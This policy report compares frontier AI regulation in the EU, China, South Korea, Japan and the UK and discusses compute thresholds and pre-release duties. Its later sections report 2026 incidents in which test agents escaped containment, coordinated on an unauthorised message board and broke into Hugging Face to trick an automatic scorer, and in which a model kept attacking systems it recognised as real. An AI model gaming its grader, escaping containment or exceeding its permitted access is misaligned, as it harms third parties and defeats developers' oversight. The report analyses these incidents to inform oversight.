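The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

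The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office also asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The background to that question was clearly the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel on October 9 to discuss such incidents, and the panel then helped the AI Office write further questions. The office sent these to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, and to say whether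 the escape had affected the EU and what they had changed since.

The companies had already reported incidents to the AI Office. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, her officials still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said they also suspected that developers did not always know what their own agents were doing. Developers cannot meet a reporting deadline for incidents they have not noticed. The AI Office can demand better monitoring, but the companies have to do it themselves.

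On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine or restricted a model under these rules.

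### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

A formal case would have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think this exempts the summer's incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that, although the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing phase, the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

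That reading is hard to support. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent's escape does not fit that definition well. The exemption does exclude testing "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of such testing describes planned trials, not accidents.

The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, so once a company sells a model, officials can ask how well it assessed the risks of building it. Bloomberg's sources suggest a case of this kind, based on a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also protects only models not yet on the market. This may be why the AI Office asked which models were involved, since the company could not rely on the exemption for any model already on sale in Europe.

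A recital in the EU's AI Act excludes models that a developer uses purely for internal processes, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A company could therefore run its most capable model internally for months, and the Commission might have no clear right to intervene until release. The Code's signatories have agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the Code is voluntary, so this commitment is weaker than a duty under the Act.

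### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for frontier models. High-risk systems are AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. The EU delayed these rules mainly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

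The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* made this point while lawmakers were still negotiating the Omnibus. The Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

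### Has the Act changed what American developers do?

The EU's rules most clearly change what officials learn. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. No federal law required OpenAI to notify the US government. Signatories must also give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, which no American agency can demand.

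It is much harder to show that the Act changed what companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, before the European duties began. Meta published one in February 2025 and refused to sign the Code a few months later. California's law now requires similar documents, so a new disclosure in 2026 may not be a response to the European rules. The Code has at least influenced ideas about what these documents should look like. The evaluator METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) primarily on the Code and only secondarily on sources such as California's SB 53.

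There is even less evidence on testing. The Commission holds its technical talks with developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it has not published an example of a company adding a test or delaying a release as a result. The talks are confidential, so unpublished examples may exist. In October the AI Office reportedly found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the incidents were insufficient, which at least suggests that officials read them critically.

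European rules can also lead a company to withhold a model. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was mostly about data protection, so it is weak evidence about the AI Act, but it shows that companies may act on a threat to leave.

### Objections to cost and vagueness

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators. The idea of using them comes from the Code and, more loosely, from a recital. Yet Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges companies to use outside experts to test a very capable model. If the Commission treats a voluntary code as the only acceptable way to comply, companies like Meta have little choice about following it. The best reply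 is that they can still propose another way to comply, which would be more convincing if the Commission published an example it had accepted.

Companies also find the rules vague. "Adequate" security and "acceptable" risk are open to many readings, and a company that misreads them could be fined 3% of its turnover. More precise rules would be easier to follow but would go out of date quickly, and the Code already turns much of the Act's general language into deadlines and lists. The AI Office also sent companies guidance on outside evaluation with its August requests, though this would have been more useful when the duty began a year earlier.

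In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. They eventually got a delay for the high-risk rules, where the argument about cost was stronger because those rules affect many small businesses that only use AI. The systemic-risk duties fall on about ten developers, judging by the number that got the safety questions. A few weeks of testing and a long report cost little compared with training such a model. A delayed launch may cost more, but a company can avoid most of the delay by booking its evaluators early.

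Others worry that the AI Office is too weak to use its powers. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU also faces political pressure from Trump, who has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies. Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably add to the dispute, so the Commission may hesitate to restrict an American model even when its own evaluators recommend it.

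## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a company that signs the Code of Practice sends officials a report when it releases a powerful model, but doesn't have to wait for their answer. China makes companies wait for officials to answer, but only for services offered to the public. South Korea has binding safety duties with very small fines, Japan's law has no penalties, and the United Kingdom relies on a testing institute with no legal powers.

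### How a Chinese service gets permission

Seven Chinese government departments, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on July 10, 2023. According to Conventus Law (2023), the rules took effect that August 15. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and tools that a company builds for its own use, so a Chinese developer can train a very capable model and use it internally without applying to the CAC.

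In China, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. That condition is broad enough to include almost any chatbot that can discuss the news.

The company tests the service itself, or pays someone else to, and writes a report on the results. It sends the report to the provincial branch of the CAC, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and may question the model themselves, then pass the application to the central office in Beijing. If the central office accepts it, the company can launch the service. A business that builds an app on a model that someone else has already filed completes a simpler registration with the local branch.

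The Chinese term for this procedure, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record, but in practice companies have to wait for approval and can be refused. In July 2024 the Financial Times described officials putting long lists of questions to models at companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee at one AI company said that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. Still, most serious applicants seem to win approval eventually, since the CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

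### What the Chinese test measures

The details of the test are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard and are themselves subject to the test. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But Tech Jack Solutions points out that a recommended standard becomes mandatory in practice once the CAC relies on it, and this one was written to support the filing process.

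The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025, translated title) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

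| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
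| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

With the minimum sample sizes, a model passes the three question tests if it gives at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, refuses at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuses no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The last limit stops a company from passing with a model that won't discuss anything sensitive. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and other subjects including gender and health.

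The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can pass even if it does badly on one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about privacy, so about 10 of them would come up in a random sample of 1,000. A model could get all 10 wrong and still score 99%. The company also writes its own question bank, and the standard sets the number and subjects of the questions but not their difficulty. The officials' own questions are therefore an important check.

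### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

The 31 risks do not specifically include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over a model. An assessor could interpret some of them broadly enough to cover a recipe for a weapon, for example as content that promotes terrorism or endangers someone's health. But a company could fill its question bank without any questions about pathogens. The question tests also measure only what a model produces in response to a prompt, so they would not test whether an AI agent could break into a network.

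The standard requires providers to look for backdoors in their models, fix flaws in the software they use, and watch for malicious inputs. These steps protect the service from hackers, but they don't measure how much the model could help a hacker attack someone else.

The standard was based on a February 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That document told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI could deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. However, it set no pass mark for any of these risks.

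More recent Chinese policy covers these dangers in more detail. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, includes the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring and assessment of AI risks. But the framework is only guidance and the amendment contains no test or threshold, so neither requires a company to measure a model's abilities in these areas before filing.

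The Measures also regulate services, so they probably don't apply to a company that only publishes its model's weights. This is a large gap because many of the best Chinese models have open weights. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities, but the Chinese standard did not require its developer to test them.

### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that the law covers three areas: "high-impact" AI, used for sensitive purposes such as medical care and hiring; "high-performance" AI, meaning frontier models; and the labelling of AI-generated content. Officials called it the first law in the world with safety duties for frontier AI, but it is the first only among national laws, because the European Union's and California's duties began earlier.

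South Korea's duties for frontier AI start at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). California uses the same threshold. A company above it may have to draw up a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on what it has done. When the law took effect, officials reportedly believed that no Korean or foreign model yet met the criteria.

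A company does not need the ministry's approval to release a model in South Korea, but some of the work has to start during development, because a plan for a system's whole life must cover that stage. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises American companies to check their compliance before launching there.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (Park, 2026), which is about $20,000, or roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* lists failures that can lead to a fine, such as not appointing a representative in Korea, refusing an inspection or ignoring an order to correct a problem. A company with a poor risk management plan would therefore probably not be fined unless it ignored an order to improve the plan.

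Nobody is paying fines yet. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, so the first fines could come no earlier than late January 2027. AlgeriaTech claims that officials can still investigate during this period, but Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, says that fact-finding investigations are also on hold. Yoo's account is more likely to be right because it follows what the government confirmed the day before the law took effect.

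IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period's aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The title's criticism is fair for now, but the law may have more force later. AlgeriaTech reports that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service it judges to be a safety threat, and for a large developer, losing the Korean market would be much worse than a $20,000 fine.

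### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act mainly aims to encourage research and the use of AI. It set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted that December.

Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no penalty for a company that doesn't. It sets no compute threshold, requires no tests and gives the government no power to delay a release. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. It can also put public pressure on them. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing inappropriate images of people.

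This kind of pressure can work in Japan, where companies often follow official guidance that has no legal force. It is less certain to work on a foreign developer with few staff in the country. Japan's AI Safety Institute, established in February 2024, publishes advice on evaluation and red-teaming, but the act does not require developers to give the institute their models.

### The British institute

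The United Kingdom also has no statute on frontier models, but it has probably the strongest government testing body in the world. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of Parliament, notes in its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power.

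AISI has said its regular funding is £66 million a year, several times what the American centre gets. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), AISI will receive another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, presumably spread over several years. The money helps AISI compete with AI companies for researchers and build tests that other governments can't. Developers that cooperate get a team of experts looking for flaws in their models for free.

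In December 2026 AISI published results from a hacking test called Zero Energy, which it considered its hardest. The test simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's staff spent five months designing, building and securing it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, without human help. AISI wrote that a model had solved the test "the first time we used it".

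The simulated company had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The result therefore shows what the models might do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights, but not that an ordinary customer could use either model to break into a well-defended company. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models had carried out original security research that it had not seen from earlier models.

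The result is also a problem for AISI, because once models can complete a test, it no longer measures how much better one model is than another. If a new test takes five months to build and a model solves it in an afternoon, even a well-funded institute will struggle to keep up.

### What a developer must do with the findings

British law does not require OpenAI to act on these results, whether by strengthening its safeguards or delaying a release, or even to reply to AISI. Developers sometimes publish the vulnerabilities that AISI finds, but they decide which ones are serious enough to fix before launch.

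Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, urged developers in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also said that the government would legislate wherever necessary. It is now considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Such reports would be useful, but companies would make them after an incident or near miss, not before releasing a model.

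Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on November 30 that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles that he wants other governments to accept when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. But at home he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. Britain will find it harder to persuade other countries to guarantee independent checks while it lets companies decide whether to allow them.

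### Two committees call for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025 and took more than 70 written submissions. It concluded that British law mostly applies when someone puts an AI system to use, which lets large developers pass responsibility to customers who know less about the system. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop its release, however dangerous they think it is.

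The bill would place heavier duties on riskier systems and ban some uses. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that high-risk systems could need approval before release or use. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says the proposed bans would also cover developing some very powerful AI systems, such as superintelligence. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) counts 20 recommendations.

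Not all witnesses thought the law was inadequate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be true of privacy, but a data protection regulator is much less able to deal with a model that can break into a company's network, because the model may not misuse personal data until the attack is under way.

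Most of the committee's report is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. A second proposal, from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is closer to a law on frontier models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this committee wants a regulator with the power to require independent verification of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or prohibit a release. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but it found that they define "unsafe" differently and judge for themselves whether their models meet their definitions.

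The business committee would keep this regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Developers tell AISI a lot partly because it can't punish them, and they might share less if its researchers could also block their products. Separation would only partly solve this problem, because developers would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator. A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on their goodwill.

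Neither committee can force the government to introduce a bill. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill already before Parliament, but it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

### Legal force and testing skill

China can keep a chatbot off the market, but its published standard doesn't require anyone to measure hacking ability, so China could accept one that is as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. A country that copied China's procedure would still have to develop good tests for dangerous abilities. Britain's AISI can measure hacking ability but cannot act on the result, so a country that copied AISI would also need a law to make developers respond to the findings.

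The European Union is an intermediate case. It has legal powers over dangerous models, but its AI Office may be too small to use them well. The US federal government has some skill in testing models but no general power to delay a release. China is the only one of the six jurisdictions below that requires companies to get permission before they launch, although American opponents of regulation often warn about losing to China.

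| | Binding or voluntary | Before or after release | Risks covered | Who tests | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Binding for public services | Before, with a new assessment after important updates | Mostly content, also privacy and intellectual property | The company or a firm it hires; officials may run their own tests | Yes, by refusing to accept the filing |
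| South Korea | Binding, with fines on hold until at least January 2027 | Both, with no approval needed | Safety risks from the largest models; sensitive uses | The developer | It can reportedly suspend an unsafe service, but does not approve models in advance |
| Japan | A law without penalties | Neither specifically | AI in general | The developer, with official guidance | No |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Both, by agreement | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, loss of control | AISI | No |
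| European Union | Binding | Both, with no approval needed | Large-scale harms, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests | It can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market |
| United States | Voluntary at federal level; three states have binding rules | Both, by agreement; state reports are due by release | Mainly cyber in the June order; catastrophic risks in state laws | The NSA and the testing centre | No general power, though the Commerce Department used export controls against two models in June 2026 |

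## Which developers, models and moments to cover

A government with legal power and testing skill would still have to decide which developers and models its law covers and when their duties start. Covering too many wastes officials' scarce time on harmless models, but if the law covers too few, or the duties start too late, a model can do damage before anyone has to examine it.

### What each measure catches

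Legislators usually decide which developers and models to cover by training compute, the developer's revenue or research spending, or the model's measured capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, adds the number of commercial users. That number would identify models that many businesses depend on, but nobody knows it until after release, so it cannot trigger a pre-release duty.

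| Measure | When officials can know it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Very large training runs, whoever pays for them | Smaller models that perform as well because of better methods |
| Revenue | After the company's accounts close | Companies that sell a lot of AI | Well-funded laboratories that sell little |
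| Research spending | In advance, from budgets | Companies working at the frontier, even if they release nothing | Cheap but capable models, and people who modify other companies' models |
| Measured capability | After tests on a trained model | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that testers did not look for or could not bring out |

Compute thresholds became popular for good reasons. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that, among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are generally more capable, and that compute is fairly easy to measure and verify. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that officials could anticipate large runs because companies needed huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity.

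A model's capabilities are measured too late to trigger a duty at the planning stage, so Biden's order also used compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if the law covers it only once it finds one. A legislature can avoid this by using another measure to decide which companies must run tests, then using the results to decide what those companies must do next.

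### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token, and in many recent models they are a small share of the total. For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

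Training a model with 49 billion active parameters requires 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion, operations per token. The model reaches the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens, and the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 after about 340 trillion.

Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so a developer could plausibly take a model of this size past the European threshold. Reaching the American threshold would take almost ten times as much data. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 32 billion active parameters, was one of the best open models when it came out in July 2025. Its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the American threshold.

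### Why the count is becoming less useful

The formula works best for pre-training, which used to account for nearly all the compute. That changed after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had used reinforcement learning to teach to reason at length. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a computer grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

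Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could cut the pre-training spending to $20 million. If compute falls in proportion to total cost, a model that would once have needed 10^26 operations now needs about 1.1 × 10^25, which is just above the European threshold but far below the American one.

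A threshold based on training compute could have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. If OpenAI had kept increasing pre-training as it did for earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

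Compute may still matter despite the estimated fall in training compute for GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6 once it had learned to scale up the new methods. The GPT-5 estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, mostly because of experiments. Regulators would therefore have seen an increase in 2025 under a law based on research spending, but a fall under one based on training compute.

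Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities at a much lower cost. Suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a model with 500 billion. Training takes 6 × 10^23 operations, but generating the text takes about 10^25, at two operations per active parameter for each token. Whether the small model is above the European threshold depends on whether the law counts the operations used to generate the text.

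Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions a law would have to answer, including whether a failed training run counts and whether all later use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. States could answer these differently even if they all adopted the same number.

The training total doesn't include inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a request. A reasoning model usually does better on hard problems with more time, and a customer can run many copies of a small model in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release.

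Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that laws use compute mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous systems early and easily, though imperfectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as only an "initial filter". That is about right, because officials have good reason to look closely at a model with a very large training run, but a small run is weak evidence that a model is safe.

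### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build models, and would mostly stop using a model's size to decide what the rules cover. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office.

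They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's later actions rarely make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky. AI developers also create risks that don't depend on the size of any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the security system. A company might also connect a capable agent to a weaker model that can provide detailed information about pathogens, and the combination could be more dangerous than either alone.

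A company threshold also needs updating less often, since the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. Companies could try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but bank regulators already have tests for whether companies are under common control. Officials would probably notice such a split, because there are so few frontier developers.

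The objection that small developers and fine-tuners escape coverage is harder to answer. Training an existing model a little further can be enough to remove its refusals or teach it a dangerous specialty, and it costs a tiny fraction of $1 billion. Capabilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

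Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, but they argue that society would still need to watch the leading companies because the most advanced systems will have risks of their own. This is a good reason to regulate those companies. But because cheaper models would catch up, a pre-release duty on the leading companies would mostly provide time, which hospitals, utilities and software makers would have to use to improve their defences.

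Some proposals combine the two approaches. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the basis for its draft bill, would cover only developers that exceed both a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a threshold for AI revenue or research spending. The low compute threshold mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models. But a developer that spent $2 billion on finding ways to train with less compute could also escape the rules, because it would have to exceed both thresholds to be covered. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and gains if they also cover its competitors, but its suggestion of a yearly review is sensible regardless of that interest.

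Officials have also considered a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legally binding rules. Lawfare describes a version whose rules would bind all frontier developers, though this would still require a definition of "frontier developer".

### What happened during testing in 2026

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are strong evidence that a model can be dangerous before its release, but most proposals for pre-release requirements assume the danger starts at release.

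In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents got out through flaws in OpenAI's own systems and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced the link on July 21.

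According to METR, two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same week, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, so the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of how well they work.

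The immediate cause of the attack was agents trying to cheat on the hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents that could not find a legitimate solution looked for other ways to pass. The independent investigators found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating.

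The behaviour had started long before the tests. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a message asking other agents for a missing file, and by May 26 an agent had reached the internet. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

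After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had gained access to three organisations' real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did.

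Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That is partly fair, since the models had false information about where they were. However, in four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued anyway. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins and might never have known about them without the review.

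The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. There is some evidence of one, however, because METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those incidents may have been much less serious.

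### Duties before and after release

A duty that started only at release would not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A law that required more hacking tests but not a secure place to run them could make such incidents more common. Congress could instead attach different duties to four moments.

| Moment | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Plans to exceed a compute threshold | Notify the government, secure the training systems and monitor agents' network use |
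| First risky internal use | A more capable model gets tools that could reach other systems, or goes to staff outside the team building it | Check containment, run short tests for dangerous abilities and keep logs |
| First outside access | A customer or trusted partner gets the model | Finish the full tests and put safeguards in place |
| Major update | More capability, new tools or weaker safeguards | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |

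Notifying the government of a training run would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's agents. A duty to monitor network use and investigate anything unexpected might have, because the company would have had to follow up on what its staff saw in May. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing that only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier models, with access to the newest chips as the incentive. This amounts to a licence for training, which would give officials more control but require them to judge a model before anyone could test it.

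A developer should have to assess a version of a model before internal deployment only when it is materially more capable than those the developer has already assessed, and when staff are about to give it tools or use it more widely. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and fully assessing each one would halt research. A model that writes code in a sealed environment for the five engineers who built it poses much less risk than one that can change the company's systems.

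Regular reports are too slow to replace these checks. Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than those it sells. At OpenAI, 70 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised message and public disclosure. The episode could have fallen between two reports, even under California's default of one every three months.

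### When a released model changes

A company can make a model more dangerous by giving it tools, without changing its weights or using more training compute. A chatbot with no tools can explain how to break into a network, and the same model can try to do it if it has a web browser, a command line and some stolen passwords.

Further training is also hard to cover with a numerical threshold. Under European Commission guidelines, a business that modifies another company's model generally takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far more than someone would need to remove the model's refusals.

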